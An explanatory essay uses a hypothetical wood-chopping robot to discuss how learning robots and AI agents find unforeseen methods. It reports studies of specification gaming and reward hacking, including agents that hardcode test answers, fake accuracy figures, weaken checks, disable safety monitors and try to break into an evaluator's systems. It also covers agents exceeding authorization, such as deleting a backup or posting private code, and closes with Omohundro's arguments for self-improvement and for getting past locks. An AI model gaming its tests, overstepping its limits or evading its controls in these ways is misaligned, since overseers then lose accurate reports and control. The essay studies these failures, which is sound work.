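advantage = steps left before − steps left after − steps spent = 80 − 60 − 10 = 10

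The researchers labelled movements with a high enough advantage as positive and the others as negative. They retrained the model with this label as part of its input, then ran the robot with the label set to positive. Clumsy attempts were useful too, because the model learned from them to tell worse movements from better ones.

The main measure of improvement was throughput, the number of successful completions per hour. (The imaginary robot's 50 logs an hour could come from 50 attempts that all succeed, or from 100 attempts of which half fail.) On espresso and the most difficult laundry, practice on the robot more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate. On T-shirts and shorts, throughput rose by 50% over two rounds of practice with 300 attempts each and no human corrections. Box assembly got slower after one round, but after a second its throughput was twice the starting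 level. The team could run the espresso robot for 13 hours straight.

People kept a lot of control over this process. The policy didn't change while a robot was working. The team collected a batch of attempts, retrained the model and put the new version on the robots. Each time, they started training from the original pretrained model, because they had found that this helped avoid drift over several rounds. Amin and colleagues call their approach to experimentation "relatively naïve", since it depended on random variation in the policy and on human corrections. The robots seem mostly to have learned a faster and more dependable version of what people had shown them.

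In one test, the researchers used practice to stop the robot from folding T-shirts with the collar facing down, as it often did. They counted a fold as a success only if the collar was centred and faced up. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the robot met this standard 97% of the time, without any new demonstrations. This is encouraging, but the approach requires designers to notice a bad habit first and be able to say what is wrong with it.

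According to Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), the company's next model is a single model that performs the laundry, espresso and box tasks as well as the versions that practised each task separately, and sometimes faster, because the company included experience from that practice in its training data. What a robot learns during weeks on one job can therefore become part of a model that does dozens of jobs.

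Many businesses will get such models from the companies that develop them. Since October 2026, according to Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), outside developers in a test programme have been able to upload their own data, fine-tune the company's latest models and run them on its servers. Adapting a general-purpose model to one job can still take a lot of human work. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026) describes how a Siemens team taught a robot at a factory in Erlangen to put a transparent bag of accessories into a cardboard package. The team repeatedly collected examples, fine-tuned the model, watched it fail, and collected examples of how to recover from those failures, 2,535 episodes in all. The robot got better at packing, but people decided after each round what it should learn next.

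### Fleets that learn in service

Other teams have moved closer to robots that learn continuously. Wang and colleagues put one shared policy on 16 two-armed robots and gave them eight tasks, including restocking groceries, mixing cocktails and brewing tea. The longest tasks took three to five minutes. While the robots worked, a central computer trained on their successes, failures and occasional human corrections, and periodically sent them all an updated policy. The policy reached an average success rate of 95%, typically after a few hours of real-world experience, with the largest gains on the long tasks. The reward was 1 for finishing a task and 0 otherwise, so it did not specify how to do the task.

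In a larger experiment, described in *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), up to 96 robots shared a policy and learned by imitating their own successes. When a robot failed, the system took up to three seconds of video and joint positions from just before the failure and searched for similar moments in successful attempts by any robot in the fleet. It then gave those moments extra weight in training. The policy never copied the failed movements themselves. On a phone-packaging task, the success rate rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, so failures fell from about one in five attempts to about one in 59. The researchers measured this on two robots that had supplied no training data, so the improvement wasn't limited to the robots that had practised.

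Copying successes should also make a fleet more predictable than rewarding results does, because the policy can drift towards a variation that some robot tried by chance only after that variation has worked. The robots no longer needed experts to show them new movements, but people still had to decide what counted as a packed phone. They marked every attempt as a success or failure and put the objects back afterwards.

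A robot that practises some tasks can also get better at tasks it hasn't practised. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) let general-purpose robot policies practise many tasks at once, then tested them on others. When the practice tasks were varied enough, performance also rose on the unpractised tasks, including those with different kinds of objects. Gains carried over much more with methods that learned to estimate the value of each movement than with methods that only copied successful attempts. The effect also depended on the variety of strategies that the practice tasks required. It may be weak or absent in a robot that practises only chopping, but it could well occur when a manufacturer pools experience from many customers' robots.

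### Moves that nobody demonstrated

Retraining a whole model is slow, so some researchers freeze it and let something smaller learn. In *RL Token* (2026), a team at Physical Intelligence did this for jobs that need great precision, such as driving a tiny screw or plugging in a network cable. The large model proposes the next fifth of a second of movement, and a small network, trained on the robot, edits the proposal. Training favours edits that seem likely to lead to success soon, but it also charges for their size:

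score of an edit = estimated value of the movement − β × (size of the edit)²

If β is 1, an edit of size 2 carries a penalty of 4 points, so it is worth making only if it raises the estimated value by more than 4. An edit of size 4 would have to raise it by more than 16. The penalty therefore discourages big departures from the large model's usual behavior more than small ones.

Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) reports that practice cut a robot's median time to insert a network cable from 228 time steps to 66, or from about 4.6 seconds to 1.3 at 50 steps a second. People operating the robot by remote control took 146 steps, or about 2.9 seconds. Half of the practised robot's insertions were faster than any human demonstration in the data. The improvement took only 15 minutes of robot experience, or two hours including resets and other delays.

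The robot also changed its technique. Before practice, it tended to approach the socket, back away, readjust and try again, sometimes several times. Afterwards, it usually pushed the plug straight in, and if that failed, it kept pushing and wiggled the plug until it went in. The researchers write that this behaviour "is not seen in the demonstration data".

The penalty for large edits helped the robot learn. Removing it hurt performance more than removing any other part of the system, because the small network then had to explore every possible movement. But limits can also be too tight. A rival method that could only choose among movements the large model might have produced on its own succeeded about as often but gained much less speed. The penalty limits how far the robot departs from its old movements but not what kind of change it makes, so it still allows a small departure such as a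 wiggle.

Another team reported similar surprises in *Object-Centric Residual RL for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real VLA Enhancement* (2026), after adding a learned correction to a model's movements. They trained the correction entirely in simulation and then ran it on a real robot. With the correction, the robot nudged a cube into a better orientation before grasping it and kept pressing on a drawer that the original model would have let go of too soon. Neither behavior was in the demonstrations. The researchers argue that people who record demonstrations may not anticipate such moves. That seems plausible, because a person with good hands has little reason to turn a cube before picking it up.

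Robots can also find new methods without practice. Physical Intelligence asked π0.7 to fold T-shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms, although the model had never practised folding on them and the company had collected no laundry data on that robot. The original demonstrations came from a much smaller machine, whose movements wouldn't have suited the larger arms. The model used a substantially different strategy and succeeded as often as expert operators did when they first tried the task on the same arms.

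### Choosing tools and rewriting the training code

Most of these discoveries are small changes to a movement. The wood-chopping robot's designer may worry more about a larger change, such as the robot dropping the axe and looking for a hydraulic splitter. Robots have been able to make crude choices of this kind since 2023, when Google researchers asked RT-2 which object in front of it might hammer in a nail and it picked a rock.

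*Creative Robot Tool Use with Large Language Models* (2023) introduced RoboTool, a system that uses a language model in four roles. An "Analyzer" identifies what makes the task difficult, a "Planner" proposes a way around the difficulty, a "Calculator" works out the details of each movement, and a "Coder" writes the program that the robot runs. The researchers tested whether RoboTool could choose a suitable tool, use several tools in sequence and make a tool from parts. In one test, a four-legged robot had to cross the gap between two sofas, and RoboTool had it push a surfboard across as a bridge.

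RoboTool generated better methods, in words and code, before the robot moved. The idea of using the surfboard came from a language model that had finished its training, not from the robot's practice. People had supplied the basic movement skills and the software that described the scene.

By 2026, language models were also improving the way robots learn. *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which coding agents, language models that write and run programs, try to raise a robot's success rate at jobs such as inserting pins or cutting a zip tie. An agent reads research papers, forms a hypothesis, edits the robot's training code, runs the result on a real robot, and studies the logs and videos before trying something else. People no longer approve each step. In the wood-chopper example, the agent can replace the robot's learning procedure.

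Before giving the agents this freedom, the researchers had agents write programs that reset the scene, judged whether an attempt had succeeded and kept the robot within safe limits, while people checked the results. The researchers then locked these programs so that the agents could use them but not alter them. The agents could change almost anything about how the robot learned to insert a pin, but they could not change how success was judged.

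Within those limits, the agents developed policies that succeeded 99% of the time on difficult tasks when each attempt allowed up to eight retries. Eight robots, with eight agents sharing their code, took about 40 minutes to reach near-perfect success at inserting a pin, while one robot took more than an hour and a half. Progress came from many separate ideas, some much more useful than others. Keeping the learned policy close to demonstrated behaviour raised the success rate by 10.8 percentage points, while changing the amount of data in each training step added only 0.9. All three agents that the researchers compared managed to push a T-shaped block into place in simulation, but only one succeeded with a real robot.

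The agents also produced written advice on better ways to train a robot, which is close to the suggestion that the designer wants to avoid. After the pin experiments, the researchers asked them to summarize how their training methods had developed. Agents that received this summary at the start of a different job, seating a graphics card in its socket, then reached a high success rate. The agents wrote the summary at people's request, and people passed it on.

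### Where learning stopped

The cases differ in how far learning could reach:

| System | What learning could change | What people fixed | When it changed | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forestry crane of Andersson and colleagues | Crane movements | Reward, including the price of energy | In simulation | Smoother, cheaper motion |
| Factory arm that cancels vibration | Small corrections to a path | Path and welds | During a short set-up | None beyond the corrections |
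| QT-Opt | The whole grasping policy | Reward and gripper movements | During months of practice | Pushing objects apart |
| Espresso, laundry and box robots of Amin and colleagues | The whole model | Labels and definition of success | Between batches of attempts | Mainly a faster version of the old one |
| Cable robot in *RL Token* | Edits to a frozen model's movements | Price of large edits | On the robot, during practice | Pressing and wiggling |
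| Coding agents of Xiao and colleagues | Policy and training code | Success test, resets and safety limits | Throughout the experiment | New training recipes |

In every row, people decided what counted as success, and learning changed how the machine achieved it. No machine took up a different job because it had become good at its own. New methods mostly appeared where researchers rewarded a result without specifying the movements, as with QT-Opt and the network cable. Where learning could only correct a path someone had already chosen, it made the same method more accurate. A chopping robot that learns from results would therefore probably find its own way to use the axe.

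Some cases don't fit this pattern. The vacuum cleaner's app gives advice although the robot's cleaning method hardly changes, because the advice is a separate feature. RoboTool and π0.7 produced new methods without any practice at the task, so a designer who switched off learning in use could not be sure that a robot built on a general-purpose model would stick to familiar methods.

The evidence is also lopsided, because researchers publish results about robots that improved, and a striking new trick is more likely to get into a paper than a robot that kept doing what it was shown. So these cases show that learners can find unexpected methods, but not how often they do. The cases also come mainly from research teams that wanted improvement, so they offer little evidence about what would happen if a team worked equally hard to prevent it.

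It is also getting harder to tell whether a method is new. For the network cable, the researchers could compare the robot's behaviour with a few hours of demonstrations. But when π0.7 made a reasonable attempt at using an air fryer, which nobody had taught it to load, Physical Intelligence had to search for a long time to find out where it had learned what an air fryer was. The team found two episodes in their own data in which a robot closed an air fryer, along with some data from another laboratory's robot arm, and concluded that the rest of what it knew probably came from images and text on the web. A customer who buys a model to chop wood can't easily tell which methods it has already seen if even its makers can't.

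## Does fixing the goal fix the method?

A designer who can't tell which methods a robot will find can't settle the matter by fixing its objective, because an objective ranks results and leaves open how the robot gets them. Even a robot that gains only by splitting logs may do other things if they help it split more. Any method that leads to a higher score counts as an improvement, whether or not the designer would have wanted it.

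### Paying by the piece

Suppose the designer wants every log cut into four pieces that fit the stove, and gives the reward learner one point per piece. (The figures in this example are invented.) The first blow turns a log into two pieces and each further blow adds one, so four pieces take three blows. At 50 logs an hour, the robot strikes 150 blows and earns 200 points. In general:

points = logs used + blows struck

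One morning only 20 logs arrive. Splitting them as the designer intended would earn the robot 80 points and take 24 minutes. But the robot has the whole day, and it can keep earning by splitting the same wood again. It splits each log into 40 sticks, the thinnest its axe can cut, and earns 800 points. This takes 780 blows, or a little over five hours, and the sticks burn up very quickly.

The next day the yard is full, and the robot will run out of time before it runs out of logs. It now scores most by striking each log once and moving on, because every new log brings another point. It scores 300 points an hour and leaves a heap of halves too thick for the stove. The objective hasn't changed, but the best method has gone from cutting logs far too finely to cutting each one only once.

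Both days are examples of *specification gaming*, which means scoring well on the objective while failing the task. Many researchers call it reward hacking, especially when a system exploits the measure of success.

The designer can patch the objective by giving points only for pieces between 8 and 12 cm thick, which rules out both the sticks and the halves. But a knotty log takes three times as many blows as a clean one and still earns four points, so the robot pushes knotty logs off the block and reaches for easier ones. The designer then adds a five-point penalty for every log the yard camera still registers as whole in the evening. One blow cracks a knotty log enough that the camera no longer registers it as whole, so the robot avoids the penalty but leaves cracked logs that nobody can burn.

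Each patch blocks the method the designer has just seen but misses the next one. Some researchers instead try to add a general penalty for side effects to the objective. Patches are also harder to get right when the learner is better. Suppose that one in every hundred methods the robot could try games the objective and outscores every legitimate method. The chance that the robot finds at least one such method in n random tries is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10% for 10 tries, 63% for 100 and 99% for 500. Real learners don't search at random, so these numbers are only illustrative. But a learner that keeps whatever scores best will keep the loophole once it finds it, and a wider search that finds a better swing also finds more loopholes.

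### From the bottle factory to the racing boat

Wiener described this danger in the 1960 article that provoked Samuel's reply. In his example, a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity may bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener compared such machines to the magic in old stories, which carries out wishes literally. The sorcerer's apprentice makes a broom fetch water and nearly drowns because he can't stop it. In W. W. Jacobs's *The Monkey's Paw*, a man wishes for £200 and receives it as consolation for his son's death in a factory. Wiener advised us to be quite sure that the purpose we put into a machine is the one we really want, "and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

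The factory and the broom do what their owners expected but do too much of it, so a limit on quantity would have prevented both failures. Wiener's other example, a machine that learns to fight from war games, is closer to the 40 sticks. He warned that if the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine might win on points but leave the country destroyed.

Researchers later saw learning systems do this on a small scale. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, retells several early cases that a DeepMind team collected. In one, from 2016, OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing video game, using the game's score as the objective. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, and the program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. Its boat circled there, on fire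 and crashing into other boats, and the program outscored human players by about 20% on average without finishing the race.

In the second case, from 2017, researchers wanted a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. Grasping is hard to define in code, so they had people watch pairs of short video clips and pick the better attempt. The clips showed the scene from one camera, and the hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it appeared to be holding the ball. People rewarded it for this. Replacing a formula with human judgement did not ensure that the hand learned to grasp, because people were judging how each attempt looked on camera. Mind Matters' *AI, it turns out, can solve any problem* quotes a third case, from 2018, in which a robot arm that had to slide a block to a particular spot on a table moved the table instead.

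These cases are old, and because researchers collected them as examples for study and discussion, they don't show how often gaming happens. The programs also didn't represent concepts such as a race or a grasp. Current models do, and since 2025 several groups have measured how often they still game an objective.

### How often do current agents game a test?

Most of the measurements come from coding agents, because software comes with a ready-made objective, the automated test, and researchers can record everything an agent does. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave agents 30 large programming jobs, from a small file reader to a whole operating system. Each agent could see one set of tests, which checked features separately. The researchers kept back a second set, which checked the same features in combination, as a user would need them. They then calculated:

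gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

A program that passed 98% of the visible tests and 60% of the hidden ones (invented figures) would have a gap of 38 percentage points. Nearly all agents scored close to perfect on the visible tests, but their hidden scores varied widely. The worst gap was 21 points for jobs under 10,000 lines of code and 100 points for jobs over 25,000 lines. Giving agents more rounds of improvement did not reliably shrink the gap, and sometimes widened it. One agent that was supposed to write a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a machine can run) instead produced 2,900 lines that looked up the right answers to the visible tests.

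That agent plainly gamed its objective. But Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking. That seems too broad, because an agent that honestly tries to build an operating system but connects its parts incorrectly will show a gap too. Either way, the tests pass but the designer doesn't get what they wanted.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often models take shortcuts. Each task could be done honestly but also offered a shortcut, such as a file containing the answers or a checker that tested very little. In one run, an agent that had to train and evaluate a prediction model read the checking program, saw that it never opened the trained model, and handed in an empty file and made-up accuracy figures. Across 13 models, the rate of such exploits ranged from 0% to 13.9%. Two DeepSeek models, built on the same base but trained differently afterwards, scored 0.6%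 and 13.9%, and the one with the higher rate had learned mainly by reward. Thaman tested each model on only 40 separate tasks and 35 chains of tasks, so a score of zero doesn't mean that a model never takes shortcuts. Models with rates near zero also took more shortcuts when Thaman made the tasks harder.

Models cheat even more often when there is no honest way to succeed. For *ImpossibleBench* (2025), researchers altered coding tasks so that agents could pass the tests only by cheating, and leading models often passed. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes a similar case that arose by accident. In the institute's security tests, models have to find a hidden string of characters while following set rules. A setup error made one test unsolvable, and the model taking it ran code on an outside internet service to try to break into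 the institute's own systems. Every model that the institute checked tried to cheat at least sometimes. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for one of them, GPT-5.4.

Gaming also makes it hard to know how good a system is at its task. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to measure how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% success rate, defining a task's length as the time it takes a skilled person. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and METR didn't trust either number.

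It is less clear whether stronger models game their objectives more. *ImpossibleBench* found that they generally do, Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps in stronger models, and AISI found no clear trend. The results may differ partly because of the tests used. A model that programs better has less need of a shortcut when a task has an honest solution, but it is also better at finding a shortcut when the task has none. If that is right, a more skilled chopping robot would be more trustworthy with ordinary logs and less trustworthy with a log that it cannot split.

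### Doing more than anyone asked

A system can also do its job properly but do something extra that nobody wanted. A robot that chops wood perfectly and then stacks it has not gamed its goal, but it has gone beyond its task, which is closer to what the designer is worried about.

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, studied whether coding agents overstep when given harmless requests. In one scenario, a user casually asks an agent to tidy a folder that holds two junk files, two project files and an old-looking backup with the only copy of some important passwords. The researchers compared four agents, and three deleted the backup. Claude Code overstepped in 0.0% of the paired scenarios when the request spelled out what it was allowed to touch, and in 17.1% when the researchers removed only that passage.

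This is encouraging for a designer who can write the passage. But the researchers knew which files were the traps when they wrote it, whereas a designer has to set the boundary before knowing what the robot will try.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, covered a wider range of jobs, including office work, travel and shopping. They started from 44 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, and built 286 tasks that an agent could finish without overstepping, but where nothing stopped it from overstepping. In one, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and look at a forum, and the agent posts the user's private code there. Four recent models, in various set-ups, overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6%, depending on the combination of model and set-up.

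Agents that completed the task exceeded their authorization about as often as agents overall. Letting the models reason for longer made almost no difference (19.3% against 19.1%). Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one to go beyond what they authorized. That overstates the evidence, because the researchers built the tasks from known failures and added pressures that had already caused agents to overstep. The rate in ordinary use could be much lower.

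Records of ordinary use have a different weakness, since they show only what users complained about. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined 20,574 real coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to the agent's actions. The agent had broken a rule the developer had stated in 38% of these episodes, misread what the developer wanted in 27%, and gone beyond the job on its own initiative in 10%. (An episode could fall into more than one group.) About nine in ten episodes wasted the developer's effort or reduced their trust but did no irreversible damage. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* studied 8,600 sessions and found severe cases of agents weakening the checks on their work in around 2%. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), OpenAI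 reported in October 2026 that agents may in some cases have read routine instructions as wider permission than anyone meant to give, though it had not settled on an explanation.

### Writing down the method instead

If a goal leaves the method open, the designer could prescribe the method instead. The fixed program places a log on the block, strikes the centre with a set force, turns the log a quarter turn, and strikes again. It doesn't compare methods or try to raise a score, so it cannot game an objective, and it will never make 40 sticks unless somebody programs it to.

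The robot will also fail on any log that its programmer didn't foresee. If the grain is twisted, the axe sticks. The next step is to lift the axe, so the robot lifts it with the log still attached, makes the quarter turn with nothing on the block, and strikes the block with the log. Suppose the program works for nine logs in ten (an invented figure). On a normal day the robot will fail on 40 of the 400 logs, and a person will have to stand by to pull them off the axe.

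The programmer can add rules for the exceptions, but exceptions combine. A log may or may not be knotty, frozen, crooked, cracked, wet or badly cut at the base. Those six differences give 2⁶, or 64, kinds of log, and ten differences give 1,024. Many kinds will respond to the same treatment, so the programmer won't need a thousand rules, but must know which kinds can be treated alike. The designer hoped the robot would learn this.

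A step in a method can also be a goal. "Place a log on the block" is a step, but it is a goal for whatever moves the arm, since it leaves open which log to take and how to grip it. The designer can prescribe the grip too, and then the path of each joint, but some choices remain open until the designer prescribes what each motor does. So the designer has to decide how much detail to prescribe. The tuner, with its fixed swing and adjustable numbers, is a compromise. It could still optimize for a bad target, for example if sawdust on the depth sensor gave a false reading, but only by adjusting those numbers.

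A list of steps in plain words constrains a general-purpose model less than it seems to. Each step is a small goal that the model interprets, and unlike a fixed program, the model can ignore an instruction. Tang and colleagues describe a developer who asked for a minimal change, to allow blanks in one column of a database, and got a full reorganisation.

### What goes without saying

Both remedies require the designer to write down what "chop wood" means, either as a measure of the result or as a list of steps. People rarely have to do this for each other. A neighbour who agrees to chop some wood already knows to leave the fence alone, to stop when a child wanders over, and not to leave the axe in the lawn. People wouldn't think to list these conditions, and most notice one only when somebody breaks it, just as the designer noticed that the thickness of the pieces mattered only when it was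 wrong.

The conditions also change with the circumstances. A rule against thin sticks makes sense when the stove has to burn overnight, but it would be wrong when the designer needs kindling. Tang and colleagues found that in 44% of the episodes where an agent misread a developer's intent, the developer had left an important gap in the request. One agent, asked to split a long list into pages, made it scroll endlessly instead of adding page buttons. That is a reasonable reading of the request, and a person might have made the same mistake.

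Models that understand language have made part of this problem much smaller. The boat-racing program had no way to learn that a race has a finish, but a model like the fourth robot's has been trained on text about stoves, fences and children, and would probably infer without being told that nobody wants 16,000 sticks. Greater ability can also help a model keep to limits. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell and Harley, 2026) tested two of Anthropic's models as agents on security jobs that they could complete only by breaking the stated limits. The stronger model was 10 percentage points better at hacking and 35.6 points better at staying within the limits.

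But a model can understand what people want and still do something else. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes attempts to prevent cheating by asking. According to Rogero's overview, a model gamed the test in 80% of attempts at one task. A plain request not to cheat left the rate at 80%, and when METR told the model to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended, the rate was 95%. The increase may be chance, and newer models may respond better, but neither request solved the problem. AISI saw newer models consider in their written reasoning whether an action would be cheating, and then take it.

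The most likely reason is that these models learn from scores as well as from language. They learn what people mean from text, and further training then rewards them for passing tests, even when they pass by a trick. (Training can also leave a system with a goal that differs from its objective, which is a separate problem.) So the main worry is now that such a model will know what the designer wants but depart from it when the honest way is hard or blocked, or add something that seems helpful. Taking instructions too literally, as the genie does, is a lesser worry. All of this evidence comes from software, where shortcuts are plentiful and easy to take. A robot with an axe has fewer shortcuts, and none of these studies counted how often robots overstep.

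Agents seem to overstep less when they check with the user. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, against 21.6% for the rest, and the difference remained after the researchers controlled for the model and the type of job. Qu and colleagues found a larger difference between products. The one built to ask before continuing overstepped in at most 4.5% of runs, while the more permissive ones overstepped in up to 27.7%. The rate for a single model ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on which product it ran in. Asking may not explain the whole difference, because the products also differ in other ways. Asking is also a problem for the designer of the chopping robot, who wants no suggestions, because a robot that stops at a knotty log to ask whether it may use the hydraulic splitter is suggesting a better way to chop wood.

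## Would a wood-chopping robot have a reason to improve itself?

Besides seeking a better tool, the robot might suggest or make changes to itself, such as faster planning software or a better learning procedure, because these could help it split more wood. Some researchers argue that any sufficiently capable machine would look for such changes, whatever its task. If they are right, designers can't limit the robot to chopping just by giving it a goal that concerns nothing else.

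### A chess robot that rewrites itself

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the best-known version of this argument in 2008, using a chess-playing robot as an example of a machine that seems harmless. Omohundro (2016) later shortened it, in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, to the claim that if your goal is to play good chess and better algorithms would help you play better, "then you should try to improve your algorithms". He wrote similar sentences about resisting shutdown, gathering resources, copying yourself and protecting your goal from change.

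The fuller version in Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) rests on four premises:

- The system pursues a goal, which means that it picks the actions most likely to achieve it.
- It can foresee what would happen if it changed its own software or hardware.
- It would achieve more of its goal after some change of this kind.
- It is able to make the change.

If all four are true, changing itself is one way for the system to serve its goal, and it will do so if no other action serves the goal better. Self-improvement is then an *instrumental goal*, one the system pursues because it helps to reach another goal. The robot has a "reason" to improve itself if doing so would bring about more of what it pursues. It doesn't need to value intelligence for its own sake or have wishes the way people do.

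Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" and, in the abstract of *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), said they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". So designers can in principle counteract them, but in the talk Omohundro was pessimistic about the obvious remedies. If designers block an intelligent system from its own code, and changing the code would serve its goal, the system will treat the barrier as a problem to solve. It might add a new layer of software that it can edit. If designers give it an aversion to changing itself, it might build a second program, a "proxy agent", to run the improved computations. Omohundro called it "a hopeless task" to stop such systems from improving themselves, and advised designers to make sure that self-improving systems behave well.

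### Four premises and four robots

The argument applies very differently to the four versions of the wood-chopping robot:

| Version | Pursues a goal? | Foresees the effects of changing itself? | Would do better if changed? | Able to change itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed program | No | No | Yes | No |
| Tuner | Only a target depth | No | Yes | Only its few settings |
| Reward learner | Debatable | Not usually | Yes | Only through what its arm can reach |
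| General-purpose model | Sometimes | Roughly | Yes | If somebody gives it access |

All four would split more wood with a faster arm or better software, so this premise excludes none of them. But the argument still fails for the fixed program and the tuner. The fixed program has no step that compares it with a better program. The tuner steers towards a depth of 20 cm and might get there sooner with a higher learning rate, γ, but its rule only multiplies γ by the last error, and nothing in the robot represents γ as a number that could be different. Neither robot therefore has a reason to improve itself in Omohundro's sense.

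It is less clear whether the reward learner would have a reason to improve itself. Its policy usually doesn't predict what would happen if the policy were different, but trial and error can sometimes substitute for prediction. Suppose there is a grindstone next to the chopping block. If the robot happens to scrape its axe against the stone and then splits more logs, training may reinforce the scraping, and the robot will have learned to improve its own equipment. It is very unlikely to discover a better learning procedure by trying different movements with an axe.

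*The fantasies around “basic AI drives”*, a blog post from the Dutch research project Responsible Intelligent Systems, objects to the chess example on similar grounds. Designers define a chess program's goal relative to a search space, the game of chess, so the goal has no meaning outside the game. More computing power therefore won't lead the program to rob a bank. To the objection that a program might also search over actions outside chess, the post replies that people who build such a program shouldn't be surprised by what it finds.

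The objection holds for the tuner and for most reward learners. It is weaker for the general-purpose model, which already represents much besides chopping. That model can describe what a faster processor would do for it, and if the designer lets it edit files, it may be able to edit the ones it runs on. Whether this robot has a reason to improve itself depends largely on whether it pursues a goal at all and whether the change would be worth the effort.

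### When does an upgrade pay?

Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, argued that a system uses resources only once to make an efficiency improvement, but benefits from it for the rest of its lifetime. This is a good argument if the lifetime is long. A robot with a short job might finish before the improvement had saved as many resources as it took to make.

Suppose that an upgrade would stop the robot working for ten days and then raise its output by 20%, from 400 logs a day to 480. (The figures for upgrades are invented, like the 400 logs.) If the job lasts H days and the objective counts logs, the robot splits 400 × H logs without the upgrade and 480 × (H − 10) with it. Over 30 days, the upgrade reduces the total from 12,000 logs to 9,600. Over 90 days, it increases the total from 36,000 to 38,400. The break-even point is where the two totals are equal:

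480 × (H − 10) = 400 × H

80 × H = 4,800

H = 60

So the upgrade pays only if the job lasts more than 60 days. For the general case, let D be the number of days lost and g the gain in output, written as a fraction (0.2 for 20%). The robot's original speed cancels out, and the upgrade pays if:

(1 + g) × (H − D) > H

H > D(1 + g)/g

| Working time lost | Gain in output | The upgrade pays if the job lasts more than |
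|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 5% | 210 days |
| 10 days | 20% | 60 days |
| 10 days | 100% | 20 days |
| 1 day | 20% | 6 days |
| 5 minutes | 20% | 30 minutes |

An upgrade that takes longer than the job can't help, however large the improvement. A robot with a 90-day season would gain from upgrading on the first day, but once it has 60 days or fewer left, it is better off chopping. The bottom row should worry the designer most, because a software upgrade may take only minutes, in which case almost any job is long enough for the robot to benefit.

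The calculation changes if the designer orders a fixed number of logs and wants them as soon as possible. Each log takes 1/400 of a day at 400 logs a day and 1/480 at 480, a saving of 1/2,400 of a day. The robot must therefore split 24,000 logs to make up for the ten days lost to the upgrade. The upgrade saves time on a larger order, but it would delay an order of 4,000 logs from day 10 to day 19. The threshold is the same as before, since 24,000 logs are 60 days' work at the old speed.

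The robot has no reason to upgrade if it can already meet its deadline and finishing early earns nothing. Suppose the objective gives full credit for splitting 4,000 logs within 30 days and none for extra logs or speed. The robot gets full credit with or without the upgrade, so any chance of the upgrade going wrong is a reason not to install it. This doesn't show that designers can write such objectives reliably. The upgrade does help if the robot would otherwise miss its deadline. If it has 100 days to split 42,000 logs, it will fall 2,000 short without the upgrade and finish in time with it.

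The same formula helps to judge Omohundro's claim about barriers. Suppose the designer locks the robot's files and the robot would need another 20 days to get round the lock. The total time lost rises to 30 days, and the upgrade saves time only if the job lasts more than 180 days. So a breakable barrier can still work if getting past it takes more time than the upgrade would save. But a cleverer robot might get past the lock in an hour, and a job with no end date would eventually justify almost any effort.

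The easiest way past the lock might be to ask the designer. If the robot says that new software would raise output by 20%, and the designer installs it, the robot has lost only the time it took to speak. A robot with a reason to improve itself therefore also has a reason to make suggestions, which the designer wanted to avoid.

### Must a trained system maximize anything?

The arithmetic applies to a robot that calculates what would serve its goal and acts on the answer. Critics object that a trained system may instead be a collection of habits, like Alexander's blue-shooting robot. A robot that has practised only chopping has no habit of weighing up upgrades. Even a system trained to improve other systems may have learned only the steps that worked in training, and may not look for every possible improvement.

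In the talk, Omohundro argued that powerful systems would move towards maximizing even if they didn't start there. Suppose a system prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It can drive in circles forever, using up fuel without becoming better off by its own standards. Omohundro expects a system that examines itself to notice and remove inconsistencies like this, until it behaves like the rational agents in economics textbooks.

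The reply that a system will look for its own flaws and repair them nearly assumes what it needs to prove, because such a system is already improving itself. Omohundro also points to pressure from competitors, which can exploit an inconsistent system in a market or in evolution. Manufacturers will no doubt keep the robots that chop best, but this selects for chopping ability, not for planning upgrades.

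Even granting the objection, to the extent that a system plans towards a goal, it will have a reason to improve itself whenever the benefits for that goal outweigh the drawbacks. General-purpose models do plan, and training on long jobs may well lead them to plan habitually.

### Useful for almost any goal?

In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized Omohundro's list of drives into the *instrumental convergence thesis*. It holds that some means are useful for so many final goals that a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His examples are self-preservation, keeping one's goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) informally defines a convergent instrumental goal as one that most final goals make it rational to pursue.

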